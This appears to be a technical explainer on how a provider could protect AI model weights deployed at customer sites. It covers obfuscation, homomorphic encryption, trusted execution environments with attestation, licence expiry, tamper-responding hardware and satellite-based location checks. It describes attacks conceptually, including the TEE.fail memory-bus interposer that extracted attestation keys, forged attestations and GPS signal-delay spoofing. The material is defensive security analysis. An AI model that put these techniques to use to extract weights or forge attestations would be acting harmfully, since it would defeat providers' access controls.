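For years, nobody knew whether even the weaker goal was achievable. Designers based their schemes on new mathematical assumptions, and other researchers broke several of the schemes. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave a construction that is secure if four better-studied assumptions hold. Two of them concern the difficulty of solving large systems of equations that contain random errors, and one of these problems is learning with errors, to which ArrowCloak's designers tried to link their disguise. The third assumption concerns a type of group used in public-key cryptography, and the fourth concerns very simple generators of random-looking numbers.

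The construction shows that indistinguishability obfuscation is probably possible, but it requires an enormous amount of computation. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) describes the technique as "far from practical", partly because recent schemes repeat a computationally heavy encryption step for each bit of input. PSE, a research group linked to the Ethereum blockchain, aimed to obfuscate a program with at least 64 bits of input by the third quarter of 2026. A Llama 3 token takes about 17 bits, so 64 bits would hold a three-token prompt.

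Even a perfect obfuscator would not prevent copying, because the obfuscated model would run on any computer. It would, however, fix a dongle's main weakness, which is that the customer can remove the software's check for it. The provider could write the program to answer a prompt only if the dongle has signed that prompt, then obfuscate the program. The customer could not find and remove the check, so they would need the dongle for every answer. They could still forward prompts from another country to a dongle in the approved room for signing.

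### What trusted hardware adds in theory

In *Founding Cryptography on Tamper-Proof Hardware Tokens*, Goyal, Ishai and colleagues consider an honest sender who gives sealed devices to a receiver who may be malicious. The provider of the example system is in the sender's position. If the receiver can't open the devices, much more becomes possible.

Goldreich (1987) studied a protected processor that runs an encrypted program from ordinary memory. The owner can't read the program but can see which memory addresses the processor uses and in what order. If a program for checking loan applications reads one address when it approves a loan and another when it rejects one, the owner can learn the decision without decrypting anything.

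The processor could hide this by reading the entire memory whenever it needed a single number, but that would be far too slow. Goldreich found an efficient alternative, and *Software Protection and Simulation on Oblivious RAMs*, by Goldreich and Ostrovsky, develops it further. The processor keeps encrypted items in random places and moves them after use, so the pattern of addresses doesn't depend on the data. The slowdown grows only as a power of the logarithm of the memory's size, and no method of this type can make it grow more slowly than the logarithm itself.

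A conventional language model has less need than most programs to hide which memory addresses it reads. It reads all its weights in the same order for every token, so the addresses reveal little about the prompt or the weights. A model that uses different groups of weights for different prompts would reveal which groups it had used. In either case, the theory assumes a processor that nobody can open, but doesn't explain how to build one.

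*One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) describes a use for much simpler hardware, a device that holds two keys. When the user enters a 0 or a 1, the device releases the corresponding key and destroys itself.

A program with a ten-bit input would come with ten of these devices. The user receives ten keys, which unlock the encrypted program for one of its 1,024 possible inputs. The other ten keys no longer exist, so the user learns the answer for that input and nothing else. Copying the encrypted program is useless, because every copy needs the same missing keys. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to convert any standard program into this form and how to allow a fixed number of runs instead of one.

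For a language model, a 1,000-token prompt would use up 17,000 such devices, although a single chip could hold many of them. The provider would also have to supply a freshly encrypted program for every answer. Each program would be far larger than the 140-gigabyte model, because this type of encryption replaces every elementary step of the calculation with a small encrypted table. Cryptography Engineering's *One-Time Programs* (2022) gives a simpler reason why nobody uses the idea: the devices don't exist, even though they would be much simpler than smart cards. The blog's author and his colleagues tried to build one-time programs from hardware already found in phones and cloud services.

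### Calculating with encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers it cannot read. The toy keys from the earlier explanation of signatures, with the private number 7 and the public numbers 3 and 33, illustrate this. Encrypting a number means raising it to the third power, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder, which turns 2 into 8 and 4 into 31. A computer that has only the encrypted numbers can multiply 8 by 31 to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. The key holder raises 17 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 8, which is 2 × 4.

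The toy version can only multiply, but fully homomorphic encryption can also add, which is enough to approximate everything a language model does. Each multiplication uses up some of an encrypted number's capacity for further calculation, so the computer must refresh its numbers from time to time in a slow step called bootstrapping.

A provider could use this method to send a customer weights that stay encrypted even while the model runs. But the model's answers are also encrypted, and the key that decrypts them would also decrypt the weights. Someone other than the customer therefore has to hold the key and decrypt every answer.

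The model also has to use each token it produces to choose the next one. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) points out that the computer can't look up the new token in the ordinary way because its number is still encrypted. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes a system that does the lookup under encryption, so the key holder is needed only once per reply instead of once per token.

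The dongle could hold the key, but it couldn't easily distinguish an encrypted answer from encrypted weights. A customer could submit the weights and ask the dongle to decrypt them. To prevent this, the dongle would need proof that the customer had run the model honestly, which would require still more computation. Limiting the dongle's output would help. If it revealed one token number at a time, or about 17 bits, the customer would need at least 66 billion replies to recover all 1,120 gigabits of weights, which would take 21 years at 10 milliseconds per reply.

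#### How slow is it?

*Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) distinguishes systems that encrypt a language model's weights from those that encrypt the user's prompt. Most recent work on encrypted language models concerns the second kind, which protects the user's privacy on the provider's server, where the weights are in plaintext.

Even these systems are slow. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that took 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with an 8-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. An adapted version of an earlier system took 1,651.9 seconds. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time to generate each new token with a model of the same size to just under 100 seconds. An unprotected model of that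 size produces dozens of tokens a second on such hardware.

The system that keeps the whole reply under encryption is slower still. With GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, it took 544 seconds per token. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, *Static Bootstrap Placement* estimates about 26 minutes per token for bootstrapping alone.

Encrypting the weights would add to these times. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) explains that multiplying two encrypted numbers takes substantially more computation than the other basic operations and usually requires extra steps afterwards. In a test in *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024), multiplying encrypted data by a matrix took 0.275 seconds when the matrix was in plaintext and 1.259 seconds when it was encrypted, or 4.6 times as long. The steps that *MOAI* (2026) lists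 for one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model take about 24 seconds, and multiplying by the weights, which encrypting them would slow, accounts for roughly three quarters of that.

The example system has almost nine times as many weights as the model that Yu and colleagues timed. If the time per token grew in proportion, each token would take about 15 minutes. If encrypting the weights also made every step 4.6 times slower, each would take 67 minutes. As a rough estimate, a 100-token reply would probably take between one and five days.

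Another option is to split the calculation among several computers so that none of them sees all the data. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites one such system, which took about 5 minutes per token with a 7-billion-parameter model and three cooperating parties. All the cryptographic methods it reviews require the provider to take part in the calculation, which defeats the purpose of shipping the model. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a proposal for distributing encrypted weights, rejects homomorphic encryption as impractical at scale and uses ordinary encryption instead.

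### Programs that physics prevents from being copied

Quantum physics offers a way around the copying argument, because measuring an unknown quantum state generally disturbs it. The physicist Stephen Wiesner used this around 1970 to design banknotes that would be almost impossible to forge. Each note contains photons that only the bank knows how to measure without disturbing them. According to Aaronson, a forger's chance of producing one extra note that passes the bank's test is at most (3/4)ⁿ for a note with n photons. With 100 photons, that is about one in three trillion.

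In work first presented in 2009, Aaronson asked whether a program could have the same property. The customer would receive a quantum state that lets them calculate a function but not make a second state that also calculates it. They could use the state repeatedly, because reading an answer that is almost certain barely disturbs it. If the chance of a different answer is ε, the customer can restore the state to within √ε of the original. For example, if that chance is one in a million, the restored state is within one thousandth of the original.

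Aaronson proved that quantum copy protection is possible for every function that nobody can efficiently learn from its outputs, but only in an idealised setting where everyone can use a certain quantum black box and nobody can open it. The proof also covers only pirates who try to more than double their number of working programs. Outside this setting, security must depend on assumptions about which calculations are hard, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could search through every possible state. Aaronson proposed two practical schemes for password checkers but couldn't prove either secure under a standard assumption.

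*New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) reports a later result that limits copy protection without the black box. Under certain assumptions, there is a function that nobody can copy-protect, even though nobody can learn it from its answers, because a pirate who has the program itself can do more than one who can only query it. As with obfuscation, no single method can protect every program.

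Nobody could protect a 70-billion-parameter model this way today. The customer would need a quantum computer far larger than any that exists. The program would also have to survive in storage, and when Aaronson wrote, laboratories could preserve quantum data for seconds or at most minutes. Nor would the protection control where the model is used, because a customer who couldn't make a second copy could still take the only one abroad.

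### Functions that can be learned from their answers

Aaronson's theorem excludes functions that can be learned from their answers, because nothing can protect them. A customer can write their own version after seeing a few answers, as with the dongle that converts miles to kilometres. This works whether the original is a quantum state, a sealed processor or a server in another country.

Barak and colleagues noted that a function is trivial to obfuscate if it can be learned from its answers. The program that a successful learner writes contains only what the answers had already revealed, so the publisher could safely release that program.

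A language model's answers reveal less about it than the mileage converter's do, but more than those of a password checker, which reveals almost nothing to someone who guesses. If no weight were predictable from the others, a customer would again need at least 66 billion tokens of answers to recover the exact weights, and computing the weights from them might be impossible in practice. But an imitator only needs a model that is about as useful, which is the aim of distillation. Encryption doesn't prevent this, and *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* leaves such attacks to a separate defence.

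### What this means for the example system

Today, only a processor that shuts the customer out can run the model at a useful speed and still keep the customer from reading the weights. The security of the weights then depends on how hard that processor is to open or trick, which cannot be determined by mathematics alone.

The provider would also have to change the dongle so that, after the location check, it sends an encrypted key that only the protected processor can read, instead of a key the computer can use directly. The processor would have to require new approval periodically. Otherwise, after one approval, the customer could move the machine and run the model anywhere.

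Distillation would remain possible even if nobody broke the processor. The provider could borrow an idea from one-time programs and have the processor stop after a fixed number of answers until the dongle approved more. This would slow an imitator down, but a busy hospital might need as many answers, so the two couldn't be distinguished by counting.

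## Can a model's weights be locked to an approved chip?

Some processors can receive a decryption key and use it without revealing it to the machine's owner. If the customer's computer has such a processor, the provider of the example system can ship encrypted weights that the customer can run but not read. Chipmakers built this protection mainly to stop attacks through software. In 2025, researchers showed that someone who opens the case can bypass it with less than $1,000 of equipment.

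### How the processor shuts its owner out

A trusted execution environment protects part of a machine from whoever controls its operating system. The processor creates an encryption key that never leaves the chip, then uses it to encrypt everything the protected software writes to memory and decrypt it when the software reads it back. The owner can still start or stop the software, but a copy of the protected memory contains only encrypted data. According to the *Confidential Computing Primer* that the Canadian AI company Cohere wrote for its customers, the processor destroys the key when the environment shuts down.

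Early versions protected one small program at a time. Newer server processors can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside the real one with its own operating system. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Ordinary software, including the code that runs a provider's model, can run in such a "confidential virtual machine" without changes.

GPUs do most of a language model's arithmetic, so they need protection too. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Nvidia's H100 became the first GPU to offer this protection in July 2023. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes the method. Hardware firewalls close off a region of the GPU's memory from the rest of the computer. The confidential virtual machine encrypts the weights before sending them to the GPU, which decrypts them only inside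 that region.

The H100 relies on firewalls to protect its memory and does not encrypt it during use. But that memory is in the same package as the GPU, so tapping it is much harder than tapping the plug-in memory modules beside an ordinary processor.

Around the start of 2026, elsiejang1 compared the chips that leading American AI companies use and found that only Nvidia's GPUs had this protection built in. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium lacked it, and AMD's GPUs depended on the main processor's protected mode. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* also describes a way to bridge a protected processor to an unprotected AI chip. The bridge may leak information through side channels, indirect clues such as the timing of data transfers.

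The provider can't see whether the customer has switched the protection on, so it asks for an attestation. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware calculates a short fingerprint, called a measurement, of the software being loaded. Changing a single character of the software gives a completely different measurement. The processor signs the measurements along with a fresh random number from the provider, and the signature traces back to a key that the manufacturer put in the chip. The provider compares the measurements with those of the software it approved.

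An attestation covers the software the computer is running, which a dongle's reply does not. If a customer removes the licence check from the program, the program's measurement changes, so the altered program never receives the key.

### One deployment, step by step

Nvidia publishes a reference architecture, a plan other companies can build from, for running a provider's secret model on a customer's own servers. Nvidia presents the plan, last updated on 1 June 2026, as a way to protect both the provider's weights and the customer's data.

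With the steps from Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the provider of the example system would deliver its model like this:

1. The provider builds and signs the virtual machine's software, including the program that runs the model.
2. It encrypts the 140 gigabytes of weights. It places the key in a key-management server at the customer's site, along with a policy that lists the conditions for releasing it.
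3. The customer prepares a server, turns on the protected modes of the processor and the GPU, and starts the provider's virtual machine.
4. A verifier sends a fresh random number. The virtual machine collects signed evidence about the processor, the GPU and its own software, all tied to that number.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with the approved values.
6. If everything matches, the key-management server sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.
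7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering prompts.

The verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware (the software built into the hardware), a changed virtual machine, a GPU in the wrong mode, disabled security features and certificates the maker has revoked.

In Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, the customer's administrators can turn the server off or block its network connection, but their usual tools can't read the weights. The provider gets no access to the customer's infrastructure or stored data. But the customer has to run a sealed virtual machine that someone else wrote, and the hardware does not protect the customer if that software is malicious. Nvidia suggests that customers with sensitive data may want a source-code review or an outside audit.

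#### The key server

The key-management server is in the customer's building, and Nvidia says its plan doesn't cover the threat of a compromised key-release administrator. One precaution is to put the key in a hardware security module, a sealed device that stores keys and controls their use. Fortanix (2025) announced an on-premises platform with Nvidia that releases keys through such a module.

The module does much the same job as the dongle in the example system, but the key goes only to a processor that has passed attestation. A provider that also wanted a location check could add one to the release policy.

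RAND set a higher standard for models that need protection from leading cyber-capable institutions. According to elsiejang1, the standard requires a trusted execution environment that resists physical attack, and a key that is created inside it and never leaves. The environment may run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. A provider following Nvidia's plan could meet this last requirement by having its code audited. The plan does not meet the other two, because it does not cover physical attacks and its key comes from a server that keeps a copy.

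#### Mistakes in approved software

A measurement shows that the software is the version the provider approved, but approved software can contain bugs. If a carefully written prompt made the model's program return part of its memory, the customer might receive some of the weights in an ordinary answer. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* leaves such flaws to the application's developer.

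The protected mode itself has some gaps. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an independent study of Nvidia's GPU protection, found that the contents of messages between processor and GPU were encrypted, but some of the data used to manage the message queue was not. Access to that data is far from enough to steal a model's weights. The study also found that Nvidia's proprietary components made the system hard to analyse, so outsiders can't easily tell what else might be exposed.

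### Products and performance

Cohere sells a service called Model Vault Encrypted, which runs its models in a confidential virtual machine with an Nvidia GPU. Intel's attestation service checks evidence from the virtual machine, and the customer's computer does not send a prompt if the check fails. This mainly protects the customer's prompts from Cohere and the cloud operator.

Other products use the same hardware to protect the provider's weights from the customer. Nvidia lists a system from Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, that protects proprietary weights on customers' premises. Deepgram, which makes speech models, does the same with Fortanix. Nvidia also describes a version of Google's Gemini that runs on customers' own servers.

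On 21 October 2026, Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets AI developers run their models on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The developer operates and verifies the environment itself, so the arrangement suits a developer who rents someone else's machines better than a customer who wants to run the model without the developer's involvement.

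Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the security company OPAQUE wants to make a common format. It lets a provider state where its weights may be decrypted and withdraw access later. OPAQUE says it ran the full exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The 91 checks in the public test suite use made-up certificates and skip the GPU's cryptographic evidence, so they test only the software's logic, and a developer who passes them all still needs to test the real hardware.

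All this protection slows the model only slightly. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* compares the same 397-billion-parameter model with the protected mode on and off. Across 14 combinations of prompt length and number of users, the protected version produced between 1.0% and 7.5% fewer tokens per second, with an average loss of 3.9%. The advertised "up to 98%" of normal performance is therefore closer to the best result than to the typical one. Nvidia made these measurements on its own hardware, and the published table omits the wait for the first token. Even so, the slowdown is tiny compared with that of homomorphic encryption, which would need days to produce a short reply.

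### Licences that expire

A provider can approve a chip for a limited time by signing a small licence file that names the chip, the model and an end date. The protected software checks the signature with the provider's public key and runs only if the details match. Changing the date invalidates the signature, and a copy of the file won't work on another chip. A courier can carry the file into a building that has no internet connection. Petrie's proposal would license AI chips themselves in a similar way.

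Checking the date is harder than checking the signature. The customer controls the server's ordinary clock and could keep setting it back. A provider's server can send a signed copy of the correct time, but only to a connected machine. An isolated machine needs its own battery-powered, tamper-protected clock.

A licence can instead allow a fixed amount of use, such as a million answers. The software then has to count its answers. If it keeps the count in an ordinary file, the customer can save a copy when the count is zero and restore it when the licence runs out. The software therefore has to keep the count in a hardware counter that can only go up.

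Counting hours of operation has a different weakness, because the count stops when the machine is off. A 30-day licence would allow 720 hours of use, which would last almost a year if the customer ran the model for two hours a day.

#### Withdrawing permission

The provider can withdraw permission from a connected site by removing the chip from its approved list, so that the key server refuses the next request. But Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so a server that never restarts could keep running after the provider has withdrawn its approval. The provider can fix this by adding a regular check to the virtual machine's software, such as one that requires a new signed licence every hour. The customer can't easily remove this check, for the same reason that they can't remove any other part of the measured software.

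At an isolated site, a provider that wants to withdraw a licence has to wait for it to expire. With 30-day licences, this could take up to 30 days, and would average 15 if the reason for withdrawal arose at a random time.

| Condition | Connected site | Isolated site |
|---|---|---|
| Run only on a named chip | Yes | Yes |
| Stop on a given date | Yes | Only with a protected clock |
| Stop after a number of answers | Yes | Only with a counter that nobody can reset |
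| Stop when the provider withdraws approval | At the next check | When the current licence ends |
| Reject a chip type after researchers break it | At the next check | After someone delivers a new list |

The last row matters because verification depends on current information. In Nvidia's plan for software containers, a common way to package programs for servers, the verifier can pass evidence about the hardware to online services run by Nvidia or Intel. An isolated site needs its own verifier, which will keep accepting a chip whose security has been broken until the verifier is updated.

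Shorter licences reduce these delays but make the customer more dependent on the provider. If a hospital needs a new file every day, one missed delivery stops the model, even if the hospital has done nothing wrong. A grace period would help the hospital but give a dishonest customer the same extra time.

### Opening the case

The protections described so far depend on the processor's private keys staying secret. In October 2025, six researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and van Schaik LLC published an attack on those keys.

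In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and lets a recorder capture the traffic. They built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons, for less than $1,000. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The attacker also needs full control of the server's operating system, which a customer who owns the server already has.

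Two other attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, had also used interposers, but on DDR4, an older type of memory. The TEE.fail interposer worked on DDR5, the type in newer servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) links the two DDR4 attacks to third-generation Xeon processors and adds the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6 to the affected platforms. As SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains, the move to DDR5 made it possible to attack the latest confidential virtual machines, which Nvidia's GPU protection depends on.

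Chuang and colleagues tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 server processors. From an Intel machine that counted as fully up to date, they extracted the key used to certify the machine's attestations. On the AMD machine, they extracted signing keys from a standard encryption program running inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding feature is meant to stop the host's software from reading encrypted memory, but it doesn't hide the signals travelling to the memory module.

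#### Why encrypted memory leaked

The processors encrypted their memory traffic throughout the attack. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same place always produces the same scrambled result. The researchers exploited this without breaking the encryption itself.

Suppose a program repeatedly stores a yes or a no at one address. An observer recording the encrypted values sees 7F, C2, C2, 7F and can't decrypt them. But if the observer knows that the first answer was yes, they can infer that 7F means yes and C2 means no, and read every later answer. With enough known values, the observer can build a dictionary of encrypted values and their meanings.

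A program that signs messages can leak a secret in a similar way. To save time, it may prepare a table of values and fetch entries from it in an order that depends on a secret number. An observer who recognises the scrambled entries can follow that order. If the table has 16 entries, each fetch reveals 4 bits of the secret, so 64 fetches reveal a 256-bit number.

In signatures of this type, the secret number is the k in the equation that exposed Sony's key for the PlayStation 3:

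s × k = z + r × d

An observer who learns k directly needs only one signature, because the private key d is then the only unknown. For example, if s = 5, k = 4, z = 2 and r = 3, the equation becomes 20 = 2 + 3d, so d is 6. Real signatures use enormous numbers and keep only remainders, but the principle is the same. Chuang and colleagues recovered the Intel key from a single signing operation.

A processor can avoid the weakness by mixing a new value into the encryption at every write, so that the same data is encrypted differently each time. It then has to store and protect extra information for every block of memory. Intel's earlier design for personal computers used stronger encryption than its servers do now, but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel weakened the encryption to protect up to a terabyte. Customers wanted the larger size, and a 140-gigabyte model, for example, would not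 fit in 512 megabytes.

Chuang and colleagues say Intel indicated that no update to the processor's internal code can change the memory encryption on existing chips. They therefore expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

#### Forged attestations

With the Intel key, the researchers could sign a statement that any computer was a genuine, protected TDX machine. They could also present a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They tested this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network. The applications, one for programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no protection.

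Chuang and colleagues didn't attack Nvidia's reference architecture, but it relies on the same combination of processor and GPU evidence. A customer of the example system with a stolen attestation key could falsely attest that an ordinary virtual machine was a protected one. The key-management server would find the signatures valid and send the decryption key. The customer would then save the weights from ordinary memory, without tapping the GPU. As Help Net Security points out, a valid signature can't show whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key from the hardware.

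If the provider accepts any up-to-date processor of a certain type, the customer can buy another one and steal its attestation key instead of attacking the licensed server. The provider can prevent this by accepting only specific approved processors, which Chuang and colleagues suggest as a defence for machines in physically secure places. Some blockchain projects have started doing this, or checking that a machine is in a trusted cloud data centre. In the example system, a list of approved processors would force the customer to attack the licensed server, which is in the customer's own building.

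#### What the makers promise

Intel's advisory treats such physical attacks as outside the scope of its products' protections. AMD plans no fix for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Nvidia's threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels, and Cohere lists both as remaining risks.

This position makes sense for cloud computing, the main use these processors were designed for. A cloud company guards its buildings, and its customers mostly worry about software attacks and curious administrators. The position makes less sense on the customer's own premises. Under Nvidia's plan, the operator of the server should not be trusted with plaintext weights, yet the plan includes no defence if that operator opens the server. Fortanix announced its on-premises platform on 27 October 2025, one day before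 Intel and AMD published their advisories.

How much this matters depends on the customer. A bank with a contract and a reputation to protect is unlikely to let its staff solder recording equipment to a server, but a company set up to obtain the weights would be willing to. Of the three adversaries described earlier, the careless customer could afford the parts but wouldn't know how to use them, while a criminal group could afford them and would know how.

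VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's own CPUs. TEE.fail targeted Intel and AMD chips, so the published attack doesn't carry over directly. But Intel's memory traffic was encrypted too, and a similar attack would depend on whether repeated data produces repeated patterns when encrypted.

### Why revoking a key doesn't bring back the weights

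When a provider learns that someone has extracted a processor's key, it can add that processor to a revocation list. Verifiers will then reject the processor's attestations, including forgeries signed with the stolen key. But revocation does not affect weights the customer has already saved as plaintext.

The provider may not find out in time, or at all. Chuang and colleagues attacked several systems, including BuilderNet, which assembles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and profit, undetected, from advance knowledge of other people's trades. A customer who copies weights has even less reason to do anything the provider would notice.

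They also attacked Secret, a blockchain whose protected machines all share one master key. They extracted a single machine's private key and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. A provider can avoid that mistake by giving each customer a different key but, as with dongles, every copy still decrypts to the same weights.

The risk grows with the number of customers. If each of 100 sites independently has a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With ten sites, it is just under 10%. A provider could therefore get more protection from choosing a few trustworthy customers than from a small improvement in the hardware.

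### Hardware that responds to tampering

An interposer works only if the attacker can reach the connection between the processor and its memory. Several proposals would prevent that access, or make the machine destroy its secrets when someone attempts it.

#### Sealed enclosures

Banks already use hardware security modules that erase their cryptographic keys when someone breaks into the module. The most secure types wrap the circuits in a mesh of fine conductors. Drilling through the mesh breaks or short-circuits some of the conductors, and the module detects the change and wipes its memory. A battery keeps the detector running while the module is unplugged.

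Such a module protects the key only while the key is inside it. If the module accepts a forged attestation, it will send the key to the attacker without anyone touching the mesh. To stop a TEE.fail attack, the enclosure has to surround the processor and memory that run the model.

That is a much bigger engineering problem. Each GPU in Nvidia's speed test had a power limit of 1,100 watts, so a server with eight of them can give off 8.8 kilowatts of heat from the GPUs alone. The enclosure needs openings for cooling, power and network cables, and every opening could let in a probe. A technician also couldn't replace a faulty memory module without setting off the alarm. The "secure weight module" of Gekker and colleagues would have the same problems, which helps explain why they expect it to take years.

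#### Keys that exist only while the chip is on

A physically unclonable function is a circuit that generates a key from tiny irregularities in a chip. In some kinds of memory, for example, each cell settles on 0 or 1 when the power comes on, before anything is written to it. Most cells in a chip settle the same way every time, but the pattern differs from chip to chip. The chip corrects for the few cells that vary and turns the pattern into a key.

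Manufacturers already use this method in some commercial chips. A thief who opens one while it is switched off won't find a stored key, and opening it may disturb the irregularities the key depends on. But the method doesn't protect the key during use. TEE.fail recovered keys by watching a running processor, so how the chip had produced them at startup would have made no difference.

#### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

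The most ambitious design adds a separate security processor that controls what the AI chip may do. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo calling for research on the idea, aims for a device that nobody can bypass, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently breaking it.

Instructions for the AI chip would have to pass through the security processor, which could require an unexpired licence for large calculations. It would check the date using a tamper-protected clock. The processor could also restrict encrypted weights to particular devices with the same protection. Governments could agree on new rules and load them as signed updates, without replacing the hardware.

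The memo considers several ways to detect a break-in. One is the conductive mesh that security modules use. Another is to send radio waves through the inside of the case and look for changes in how they travel. If either method detects a break-in, the device could destroy itself with nanothermite, a material that burns at a very high temperature.

All of this has to work without mains power, or an attacker could unplug the device and open it. The memo suggests batteries, a power supply during shipping, or a fail-safe that triggers the destruction when the power runs out. With the fail-safe, a battery running flat in a warehouse could destroy an expensive AI chip that nobody had tampered with.

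In 2024, the memo rated the parts of the design at levels 2 to 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale and called for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. It does not cover the security of the assembly chain. An attacker who altered a device before it was sealed would not need to get past the mesh.

| Hardware | Status | Effect on an attack like TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Protected processors and GPUs | On sale | None on the Intel and AMD platforms affected |
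| Security module that stores the key | On sale | None if it accepts a forged attestation |
| Physically unclonable function | In some commercial chips | None, because the key leaks during use |
| Tamper-responding enclosure around a whole AI server | Design | Blocks it if the attacker can't get inside unnoticed |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Design | The same, with rules that governments can update |

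Even a self-destructing enclosure protects the weights only on the machine it surrounds. If the provider accepts attestations from both sealed and ordinary servers, a customer can attack an ordinary one. To prevent this, the provider would have to restrict the weights to sealed machines and turn away customers who had already bought ordinary ones.

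## Can a satellite receiver prove where the software is running?

An attestation identifies a processor and the software it runs, but not the country the processor is in. The example system relies on the satellite receiver in its dongle to determine the country. A receiver calculates the position of its own antenna, so the provider must also know that the signals came straight from the satellites and that the computer running the model is next to the antenna.

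### How a receiver finds its position

GPS, the American satellite navigation system, and Galileo, the European one, work the same way. Each satellite continuously broadcasts the time and its position. The signal travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a receiver with a perfect clock could calculate its distance from each satellite using the signal's delay.

The satellites carry atomic clocks, but an ordinary receiver has a cheap one, and an error of one microsecond changes every distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as another unknown and uses one equation for each satellite:

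c × measured delay = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c × b

Here c is the speed of light, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's position, (x, y, z) is the receiver's position and b is how far the receiver's clock is ahead. The four unknowns are x, y, z and b, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. If it has more, it can check whether their equations agree.

A toy version on a straight road needs only two transmitters. One is at kilometre 0 and the other at kilometre 600, and a receiver between them measures delays of 1.5 and 2.5 milliseconds:

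x/300 + b = 1.5

(600 − x)/300 + b = 2.5

Adding the equations gives 2 + 2b = 4, so the clock is 1 millisecond ahead and the receiver is at kilometre 150.

A GPS signal reaches the ground at only about 10⁻¹⁶ watts. A phone can often pick it up near a window, but a receiver in a server room inside a concrete building usually needs an outdoor antenna and a cable. In the example system, the customer owns the roof, the antenna and the cable.

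### Location instead of a password

In *Location Based Authentication*, Denning and MacDoran (1996) presented CyberLocator, a system that would let people log in to a computer only from approved places. They suggested export control as one use. They considered it nearly impossible to enforce export controls on software posted on a server, because the server had no reliable information about where its users were.

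CyberLocator's sensor recorded the raw signals from up to 12 satellites and sent a compressed copy of about 20,000 bytes. It did not send coordinates because a user could have replaced them with false ones. The host computer recorded signals from the same satellites at the same time and compared the two recordings to locate the user's antenna to within a few metres. The two sites had to be within 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres of each other to receive some of the same satellites, although a third sensor between them could extend the range.

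Denning and MacDoran called these recordings virtually impossible to forge. The recording changed every five milliseconds, and its contents depended on tiny irregularities in the satellites' orbits and on errors that the American military then deliberately added to civil signals. A thief who took the sensor home would only record the signals received there.

Trei (1996), in *GPS-based authentication*, told Denning and MacDoran that members of the cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for cryptography enthusiasts, thought the system was easy to spoof and leaked sensitive location data. Another subscriber, in *Re* (1996), took the announcement for an April Fool's joke and pointed out that position information is only a set of delays between the satellites' signals.

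An attacker can change the calculated position by changing those delays. On the toy road, the second signal arrives 1 millisecond after the first at kilometre 150, and a third of a millisecond after it at kilometre 250. Delaying the first signal by two thirds of a millisecond therefore moves the calculated position from kilometre 150 to kilometre 250. An attacker who delays live signals doesn't have to predict the irregularities, because the signals already contain them.

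The five-millisecond limit was also weaker than it looked. A fast modem of the time needed more than five seconds to send 20,000 bytes, so the host had to accept recordings that were several seconds old, which would have given a forger the same few seconds to work. In May 2000, the United States stopped adding the deliberate errors.

### A key that depends on position

The dongle in the example system checks its position against a list of approved areas and releases the key only if it is inside one. Scott and Denning (2003), in *Geo-Encryption*, rejected this kind of check because someone who tampered with the device might bypass it. They wanted the key to be calculated partly from the position.

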